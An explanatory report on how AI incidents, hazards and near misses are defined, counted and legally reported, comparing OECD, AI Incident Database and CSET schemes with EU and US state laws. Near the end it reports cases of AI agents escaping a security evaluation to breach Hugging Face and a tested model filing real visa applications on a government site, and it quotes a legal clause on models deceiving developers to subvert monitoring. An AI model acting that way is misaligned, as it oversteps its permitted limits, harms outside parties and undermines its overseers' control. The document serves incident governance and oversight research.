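# Defining and Classifying AI Incidents, Hazards and Near Misses

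## Deciding whether an event is an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or, on some definitions, comes close to causing it. Examples include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a fraud-detection program wrongly accusing thousands of families. People record such events for much the same reason that aviation authorities investigate plane crashes, so that those who build, buy or regulate the next system can learn from what went wrong with the last one. These records are needed even when systems are tested before release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers can check only for the failures they anticipate, and real use produces others.

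Discussions of AI incidents often refer to two public collections. The first is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in November 2020 and is run by a small non-profit organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Contributors submit material such as news articles and court filings, and human editors decide what to include. The editors aim to make similar incidents less likely to recur, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The second is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs to give policymakers evidence. AIM draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, according to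 the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

Anyone who keeps a record of AI incidents has to decide which harms count, whether the harm must have happened or a possible harm is enough, how closely the AI must be linked to the harm, and how to separate one incident from the next. AIID and AIM answer these questions differently, so their totals do not measure the same thing.

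### The OECD's definitions

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classifies an event as an incident if the harm is actual and as a hazard if the harm is potential. Several other bodies have since borrowed this scheme. It is based on a review of more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws, most of which centre on the same distinction.

More exactly, an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of any of these kinds:

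- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard uses the same wording and list of harms as that of an AI incident, except that the system "could plausibly lead" to the harm. Three other terms grade events by severity.

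| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI incident | Any of the four kinds of harm has happened |
| Serious AI incident | A death or serious harm to health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may strain its own resources to the limit or beyond |
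| AI hazard | An incident could plausibly follow |
| Serious AI hazard | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |

Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is an incident. Near misses count as hazards. Under the definitions in the table, a disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible to be a serious incident. A power cut that engineers repair within a day is therefore an incident but not a serious one, however many homes lose electricity, unless it meets another criterion, for instance because someone died as a result.

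Perset and Aranda add notes that considerably broaden the four kinds of harm. "Use" includes deliberate and accidental misuse, and uses the maker never intended, so a scam that uses a cloned voice counts even if the cloning software worked perfectly. Harm can also occur before anyone deploys a system. For example, a company may infringe copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Health includes mental health. Damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and disinformation count as violations of rights, while financial losses and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property. Election interference counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and as harm to communities elsewhere. The definitions cover a series of events as well as a single event because small incidents can add up to a serious one.

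The scheme covers nearly everything a reasonable person would call harm, so the kind of harm will seldom decide whether an event is an incident. The harder judgements are whether the harm has happened and whether the AI led to it.

The OECD deliberately leaves some of the judgement to governments. Each jurisdiction may choose which incidents and hazards to address, and each may define "seriousness" for itself, because Perset and Aranda regard it as highly dependent on context. They set no threshold for seriousness in number of injured people, sum of money or length of outage, and no probability at which harm becomes plausible. The aim was a vocabulary that countries could share while keeping their own laws. As a result, two countries can adopt the same text and still disagree about whether an event is serious. Laws that require companies to report incidents, such as the EU's, which has its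 own definition of "serious incident", therefore have to set thresholds that the OECD did not. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard and adds 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory.

### Incidents and issues in the AI Incident Database

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the shorter definition that AIID's editors start from, "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". AIID therefore classifies an event that almost caused harm as an incident, while the OECD classifies it as a hazard. Because the definition requires only an alleged harm or near harm, and the editors work from press reports, in most cases they decide whether someone is alleging one and need not establish that the allegation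 is true.

For its first two years the database could record only incidents, and a backlog built up of reports that described real dangers but no event. McGregor and colleagues created a second tier for them, the issue, which covers harm that someone expects from an AI system but that has not happened yet or that nobody has noticed. They took the idea from computer security, where specialists record a known software flaw separately from the times it exposes someone's data. One of their blog posts gives three headlines that do not qualify as incidents. The first concerned an AI "prosecutor" in China that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy but had not yet caused any harm. Another warned that deepfakes endanger internet relationships, without citing a specific case. The last reported that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems, a weakness that nobody had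 yet exploited.

AIID received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints in the West Bank. The editors did not record an incident because none of the reports described a known misidentification. If they learned of a Palestinian whom the system had wrongly identified, they would record an incident and attach the accumulated reports to it.

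McGregor and colleagues recognized the counterargument that the system's existence may already harm Palestinians' rights to privacy and equal treatment, in which case the event could be an incident even without an error. But the editors also required that an incident be one that would not have occurred without the AI, and soldiers at the checkpoint might impose the same harms if the army removed the cameras. Calling the reports an issue keeps them in the database while the dispute stays open.

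The OECD's wording supports the argument from rights more strongly. A "circumstance" can count as an incident, the listed harms include violations of human rights, and a system can cause such violations while working exactly as intended. Whether the checkpoints are an incident or a hazard then depends on whether one regards the surveillance itself as a violation. That is a question of human rights law, which a definition of "incident" cannot resolve.

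The second tier also had a practical motive. McGregor and colleagues expected governments to make reporting compulsory and perhaps to punish those who fail to report. A company that can file an event under a lower tier, without conceding that it is an incident, has less reason to stay silent while its lawyers dispute the category. Aviation in the United States works in a similar way, but there "incident" is the name of the lower tier. An "accident" involves death, injury or enough damage and must always be reported, while reporting an "incident" is voluntary unless an authority requires it. Paeth and colleagues later announced that AIID would align its issues with the OECD's hazards. The two categories cannot match exactly as long as AIID counts near misses as incidents and the OECD counts them as hazards.

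### The link to the AI system

A news story can mention both an AI system and a harm that had little to do with it. The OECD asks whether the system's development, use or malfunction led to the harm "directly or indirectly", and the AIID test is whether the system is "implicated". *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets a stricter test, which requires a clear chain of events from the AI's behaviour to the harm. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

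Hoffmann and Frase illustrate their rule with two crashes. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. The train was AI-powered, but Hoffmann and Frase find no link between what the AI did and the crash, so they do not count it as an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They count this crash as an AI harm because the car's model had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late.

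The Uber death passes every test. A malfunction contributed to a fatality, which makes it a serious incident in the OECD's terms. The Delhi case is less clear. It could count under AIID's wording as soon as a report blamed the driverless system, since an allegation is enough. The OECD's wording could be read to include or exclude it. The AI didn't malfunction, but running trains without drivers is a use of AI, and someone might argue that a driver would have noticed the brakes, which would make the link indirect. Perset and Aranda give no rule for when a link becomes too indirect to count.

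By the same argument, CSET's test has a weakness, because whether the crash would have happened "without the AI" depends on what one imagines in its place. The crash might not have happened with a human driver on board, but it probably would have if the same AI had behaved a little differently. Hoffmann and Frase avoid this problem by also requiring a link between the AI's own functionality and the harm, so that being part of a larger system that caused the harm is not enough. This requirement, more than the counterfactual, excludes Delhi.

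None of the tests requires the AI to fail. Hoffmann and Frase count deepfake pornography as an AI harm even though the software does what its user asks, because the depiction of the victim depends on what the AI generates.

Paeth and colleagues doubt that a counterfactual test is usable in practice. Outsiders rarely know how a system worked or was configured, and even its developer may not have the logs, so it may be impossible to find out what would have happened otherwise. They do not conclude that editors should give up, since aviation and cybersecurity have long dealt with similar uncertainty. The checkpoint case also suggests that AIID's editors apply "implicated" more strictly than its definition requires, because they used a counterfactual there. For a database built from newspaper reports, it seems sensible to use a loose test for inclusion and analyze the events more closely afterwards,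 but an analyst who wants to know what AI has caused needs a test closer to CSET's.

### Counting incidents

Once editors of the AI Incident Database accept an event, they have to decide whether it is new to the database. Under their guide, a report is evidence, and an incident number stands for the database's account of one event. Editors usually add a later article about the same event as another report under the existing number.

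McGregor and colleagues call an incident a variant of a known one if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems. If the checkpoint cameras misidentified one Palestinian after another, the editors would open a single incident and file the later cases as variants, each identified by the incident's number followed by its own. Without a rule like this, the editors could face thousands of nearly identical entries about a popular chatbot or image generator.

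Some events are hard to date or to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions or when the harm ended, and that the scandal could be counted as one incident or as one for each family. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one entry for the scandal and another for a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

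AIM is prone to the opposite error, counting one event as several. It gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that anything published later is likely to appear as a separate event. A death, the lawsuit a year later and the settlement after that could be recorded as three incidents.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. These totals reflect how each database collects and counts incidents, so they don't show that the OECD found six times as much harm. AIM collects automatically and on a larger scale, splits some events into several incidents, and includes what the paper calls composite narratives, which are articles about a general pattern with no single event behind them.

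Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows that entries are a poor guide to the amount of harm. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a user who had sought support. For 2025, a language model found 12 matching entries in AIID. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which testers had elicited such answers from a chatbot, and three were composite narratives, including an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Together the 12 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the composites. In AIM, the search produced 77 matches for the same year, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composites.

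Both figures are probably far too low. Using OpenAI's published percentages and estimates of user numbers, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to a third, while the matching entries in AIID rose from two to 12. The estimate relies on the large assumption that other companies' chatbots and their users resemble OpenAI's, and they claim only medium confidence in it. It still illustrates their general point that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given use does harm.

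Mengesha and colleagues treat a database's total as a minimum, because so much harm never reaches the press that even a database with duplicates is likely to undercount most kinds. Some harms are undercounted more than others. A fatal crash or a chatbot's shocking reply in English has a good chance of being recorded, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has almost no chance. A total also measures press attention, so a rising total cannot show by itself that AI is becoming more dangerous. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* accordingly describes AIM's data as patterns of coverage that grow, come and go, or decline.

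Researchers who want a single list of incidents have to reconcile the differences between the databases by hand or by machine. For *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of what companies tell their investors about AI risks, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined records from AIID, AIM and a third public collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, all retrieved in September 2026. They counted each harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, together with any investigations, lawsuits or recalls that followed.

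The researchers first joined records that shared an AIID number or the address of a news article. Where AIM alone had reported an event, a language model checked that harm had actually occurred and that AI had played a part, which removed the hazards. They then searched for records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and a language model divided each cluster into separate incidents. The model could merge two entries that human editors at AIID or AIAAIC had already kept apart only if it judged them to be the same incident in at least two of three runs.

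The result was 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM. That is fewer than AIM alone had listed as incidents in the spring, presumably because the screening and merging removed so many records. The list may still be too long, because Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records separate when in doubt. They reasoned that a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge removes an incident from the list.

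## Telling a near miss from other hazards

A list of events in which harm occurred, like the one Allmendinger and colleagues compiled, leaves out those in which harm almost occurred. Safety specialists call these near misses and collect them because they can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. They have to decide how close to harm an event must come to count. CSET's Hoffmann and Frase count an event as a near miss if harm would have followed without "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention".

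Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car drives through the light and injures a pedestrian, they call it a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is neither, but they still call it an issue because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone another day. They define near misses as the subset of issues in which harm was imminent.

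The car does the same thing in all three cases. They differ only in whether anyone was at the junction and how fast they moved, so the label describes the circumstances more than the defect. An engineer repairing the car would learn much the same from each case, but a regulator who wants to know how often the public is in danger has good reason to separate them.

### Competing definitions

In *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, the OECD's experts Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) provisionally defined a near miss as an event in which an AI system almost caused harm but avoided it by circumstance, "not due to safety measures". They kept near misses separate from hazards. A self-driving car on sale with a known defect was a hazard, while a car that failed to stop at a junction without causing any identified harm was a near miss. They did not say whether anyone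 had to be there to be hit, so the empty junction that CSET calls an issue seems to qualify as a near miss. The OECD's 2024 definitions classed near misses as hazards, which removed the need to decide whether such a case was a near miss or a hazard.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting, again separates near misses from hazards. It defines a near miss as an event and a hazard as an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. Its example of a near miss is a self-driving car running a stop sign at a junction with no other cars. An earlier CSET paper, which Frase also co-wrote, had put almost the same event in a different category within the previous 18 months. Under the 2025 proposal, companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents, but reporting hazards would be voluntary. Dixon and Frase also count "intercepted" harm as a near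 miss, while the OECD's 2023 wording excludes harm intercepted by a safety measure.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) defines a near miss broadly, as any undesired and unplanned event that caused no loss but could have under different conditions or in a different environment. This definition excludes very little, because almost any fault would cause a loss in a bad enough environment.

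The table applies each definition to two awkward cases. The column on safeguards is an inference from the wording.

| Source | Car runs the light at an empty junction | A routine safeguard stops the harm | Where near misses belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and Frase | Issue | Issue | Among issues |
| Perset and colleagues | Near miss | Not a near miss | In a tier of their own |
| OECD, 2024 | Hazard | Hazard | Among hazards |
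| Dixon and Frase | Near miss | Near miss | Among incidents |
| Mylius | Near miss | Near miss | Apart from incidents, which require a loss |

AIID counts a "near harm" as an incident, but McGregor and colleagues' short definition does not specify how near the harm must be.

Older safety fields tend to use "incident" as AIID does. Under ISO 45001, the international workplace safety standard, a near miss is an incident in which nobody was injured or fell ill, according to OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopaedia. Aviation's usage conflicts more with the OECD's. Perset and colleagues quote an EU regulation that defines a "serious incident" as one with a high probability of an accident, so, unlike the OECD's term for AI, it can describe a flight on which nobody was harmed.

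### Near misses in CSET's records

Annotators applied the first edition of CSET's taxonomy to 100 incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the results. One field recorded whether the incident had caused harm or was a near miss. The annotators chose "harm caused" for 41 incidents and "near miss" for 15, and marked the other 44 as unclear.

The annotators had much less trouble with severity, which they marked as unclear in only 16 cases. The severity scale covers harm that happened or nearly happened, so "moderate" includes both people who were injured and people who were nearly injured. In more than two dozen incidents, then, the annotators could judge how bad the harm was or would have been, but not whether it had occurred. The form may have been part of the trouble, because none of its published answers fits an event like the empty junction. The annotators also rated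 the severity of 46 incidents as negligible, and it is hard to decide whether a minor inconvenience is a harm, a near miss or neither.

For the second edition, Hoffmann and Frase kept the near miss as a separate level for tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or physical damage, which outsiders can verify. They dropped the distinction between events and issues for intangible harm, such as discrimination or hate speech, because they found the line inherently less clear there and AIID reports often lacked the detail needed to draw it. In one of their examples, a child sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the video and perhaps the child's tears, but not the harm itself. The harm could also occur in a child who doesn't cry, and if observers can't establish whether it occurred, they also can't establish whether it nearly did.

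This was a sensible response to poor data, but it loses information. If one company's biased hiring model rejects applicants for a year and another company catches the same bias the day before launch, annotators using the second edition would not record that difference for the intangible harm, although it matters a great deal to the applicants.

### What other industries record

The usual argument for collecting near misses is that they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023), a rail-industry document, traces the argument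 to the "iceberg model", the assumption that there are 29 less serious incidents and 300 near misses for every serious incident. If AI is similar, a database that records only incidents that caused harm misses most of the available evidence.

Whether people learn from the evidence is less certain. In a doctoral thesis, Woodier reviewed 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other safety-critical industries, and found no evidence that learning from near misses had made patients safer. Hospitals defined near misses inconsistently and concentrated on incidents that had done harm. Wei and Heim are more optimistic and cite research suggesting that fewer near misses can mean fewer harmful events, but nobody yet knows the ratio of near misses to harmful events for AI.

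Several industries list the events that people must report, so staff can check whether one occurred without estimating how close it came to disaster. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives examples from the United States. A nuclear operator must report any event that sets off the reactor protection system or the emergency core cooling, even if the equipment works perfectly. In 2024 one operator reported that a plant's secondary containment, which helps to keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories must report any organism that escapes containment, even in a spill that came nowhere near making anyone ill. The aviation list includes fires in flight and engine debris that leaves by any route other than the exhaust.

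Aviation also offers a way to get people to report. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can send accounts of safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975. International aviation rules also require countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

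The success has been hard to copy. American railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some of them later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

The example of cybersecurity, from which AIID took the idea of issues, suggests that the near miss category may be unnecessary. Security specialists can record a flaw before anyone exploits it, without asking how close an attack came. This approach only partly fits AI because, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out, security reporting assumes that an attacker exploits a system and harms its operator. When an AI system gives someone dangerous medical advice, there may be no attacker, and the victim is outside the company that operates the system.

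### Difficulties with software and models

On a road or a building site, how close an event came to causing harm is partly a physical fact. McKinnon, who writes on workplace safety, ties the near miss to an uncontrolled flow of energy that makes no contact. A hammer that falls from a scaffold and lands beside a worker is an example, and one could measure the gap. Software seems to have no comparable distance to measure. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison and the user then closes the chat, how close the event came to causing harm depends on what the user meant to do, which the company usually cannot find out.

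Ortega has a related objection to the OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead". Suppose a company learns that its model will be used to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The staff on duty may not know whether serious harm is plausible, especially if none of them knows about water infrastructure. Under Ortega's proposal, the company would write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat of certain kinds. Any later event that weakens a claim in that document would be an incident, even if nobody was harmed. For example, the company might have claimed that its model could not meaningfully help a non-expert carry out a particular kind of attack on critical infrastructure. It would then have to report an incident if it found the model guiding someone through that kind of attack on an electricity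 substation.

This is probably the best available substitute for measuring distance from disaster, because staff can compare an event with a document more easily than with a disaster that did not happen. Ortega concedes that companies would have a motive to claim as little as possible, and suggests that a government body review the documents. It remains unclear how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The proposal also covers only extreme threats from the most capable public models, so it would not cover a biased hiring tool.

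Safeguards cause a different problem because a filter's blocking of a request for malicious code can be described either as the system nearly doing harm or as the system working normally. Dixon and Frase's wording makes it a near miss, and they argue that reporting such cases could reveal what prevents harm. The nuclear rule on emergency cooling supports their view. But reactors seldom need emergency cooling, whereas AI companies constantly run automated filters on their models' inputs and outputs. Sidhu and colleagues describe so many alerts that checking them is itself a burden, and a duty to report each one would give the regulator more reports than it could handle.

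The nuclear list's entry on emergency water systems specifies those that "do not normally run", which hints at a solution. An AI company could similarly leave out routine refusals and report the cases in which every routine layer failed and a last resort worked, such as an employee noticing what an agent was doing and shutting it down.

The red-light example also involves only one car at one junction, but the same software may be running in thousands of cars. A near miss in one car is evidence of a hazard in all the others, so the event and the condition that Dixon and Frase distinguish occur together. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm from one model across many deployments as an open problem in the field. AIID can file the repeats as variants, and it can record a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone in a single entry, as an issue.

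The rule on variants requires editors to tell whether events have the same cause, which works well if the flaw is specific. Wei and Heim observe that developers can patch security flaws, while failures of AI models are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. A chatbot might answer the same question safely 999 times and dangerously once. Editors who see two dangerous answers may be unable to tell whether they have the same cause.

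It is also unclear whether behaviour in a test should count. Hoffmann and Frase treat failures found in development or testing as issues. Wei and Heim also class a flaw as an issue, which can lead to an incident only once the system is exposed to the outside world. Misbehaviour in a sealed test is therefore evidence of an issue. AIID is less strict in practice, since Mengesha and colleagues examined its entries on chatbots and self-harm and found that some described safety tests.

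Wei and Heim's line seems the better one, but it depends on the test being sealed. In 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing filed incomplete visa applications on a real government website, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses another event that year, in which OpenAI's agents breached another AI company, Hugging Face. An event that affects outsiders should not be left out just because it happened during a test. But outsiders may never hear of such events. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's test went wrong, developers found similar events at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If a model tries to leave a sealed test and fails, the earlier question about safeguards applies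 again, because the barrier worked as designed.

All these problems get worse if the rule is broad. AIID's editors already need variants to keep up with repeated harms, and near misses would presumably be far more numerous. But a narrow rule must also be clear, or companies will exploit it. Wei and Heim report that when the American road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the problems concerned safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

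A separate tier for issues partly helps, since editors can keep the lower tier broad and the upper one strict. The other common approach is to make near-miss reports voluntary and confidential. Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, recommends aviation's approach because the existing AI databases depend on the press, which rarely hears about prevented harms. Experts at the OECD's workshops worried that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from volunteering information, especially about near misses.

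Dixon and Frase disagree, and evidence from healthcare gives them some support. Their *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Wei and Heim also doubt that aviation's success would carry over to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details that others would need in order to learn from a failure. They have almost no trade unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes, and their products cause harm in many industries at once.

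The most defensible arrangement is probably a short list of events that staff must report and can recognise without guessing how close they came to causing harm, with a confidential channel for everything else. Little of this exists yet. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that use AI to create their own easy reporting channels and protect staff who raise concerns. In late November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits, and that governments are demanding change.

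## Deciding whether the law requires a report

Few laws require companies to report AI incidents, so companies still have much discretion over what they report. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found such laws for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models. Each law covers only certain companies and events above a certain threshold, so an event can appear in every public database even if no one was required to report it.

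### The EU's AI Act

The EU's threshold is the "serious incident". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
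- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident", but it omits harm to communities and includes breaches of fundamental rights that are not serious. Taken literally, the list makes even one unlawful rejection by a biased hiring program a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance would limit the rights clause to large-scale breaches, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

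Two reporting duties use this definition. The first, in Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the current text. A provider must report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly an unlawful act that harms or is likely to harm people in several member states. Providers may send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the cause.

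It is less clear whether anyone has this duty today. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for others to 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. But it postponed only the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has no practical effect yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

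The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, titled *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and consulted on it until 7 November. It does not appear to have published a final version.

The second duty certainly applies. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone it. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's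 first requests for information*.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models does. The code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in the Act's definition, a mismatch that became important in 2026.

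### The American state laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
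3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first and third clauses require death or injury. The second requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). (That paper also quotes a version of the first clause that includes property damage, which Sidhu and colleagues' version does not.) Only the fourth clause covers an event before any harm occurs, and its strict conditions would exclude a model that openly ignored its instructions or one that deceived only outsiders.

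Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. Legislators then amended the Act to adopt California's term and definition. It takes effect at the beginning of 2027, along with Illinois' SB 315, which uses essentially the same definition. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Fischer and Presta. A developer will therefore be able to assess an event once for all three states, but will usually have to report it much sooner to New York and Illinois.

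Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of these governments has to publish the reports it receives. The public databases will therefore probably keep relying on the press, even for events that companies do report.

### Two cases from 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on two OpenAI models, one unreleased, and had left their test environment during an internal security evaluation. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI.

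In the other case, Anthropic was testing a model whose task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. Hoefer writes that it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

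The table applies three definitions to the two cases. Apart from the California officials' view of the Hugging Face breach, the answers are inferences from the definitions' wording, not rulings by any authority.

| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI incident | AI hazard at most |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, and doubtful on the wording | Not a serious incident |
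| California's SB 53 | Below the threshold, officials said | Below the threshold |

Under the OECD's definitions, the breach is an incident because it must have cost Hugging Face money to investigate and repair, and the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. The visa applications caused no evident harm, so they are a hazard only if a similar mistake could plausibly cause harm, for instance by filing a form in a real person's name.

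Neither case involved death, injury, or losses anywhere near a billion dollars, so under California's law only the deception clause could require a report. That clause exempts evaluations "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation at the time, but a test of hacking skills is not obviously designed for that purpose, so the exemption may not have applied. Even then, the breach would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. Hoefer's account of the visa applications mentions no deception of Anthropic.

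It is harder to tell whether EU law required a report of the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the breach, because it led to none of the four harms. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, however, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, thinks the breach was reportable but future incidents may not be. On the Act's wording alone, Fischer and Presta seem to have the better case, unless the breach seriously damaged property or violated someone's rights, for example by exposing personal data.

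The Act may also not cover one of the two models, which was unreleased, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases at all.

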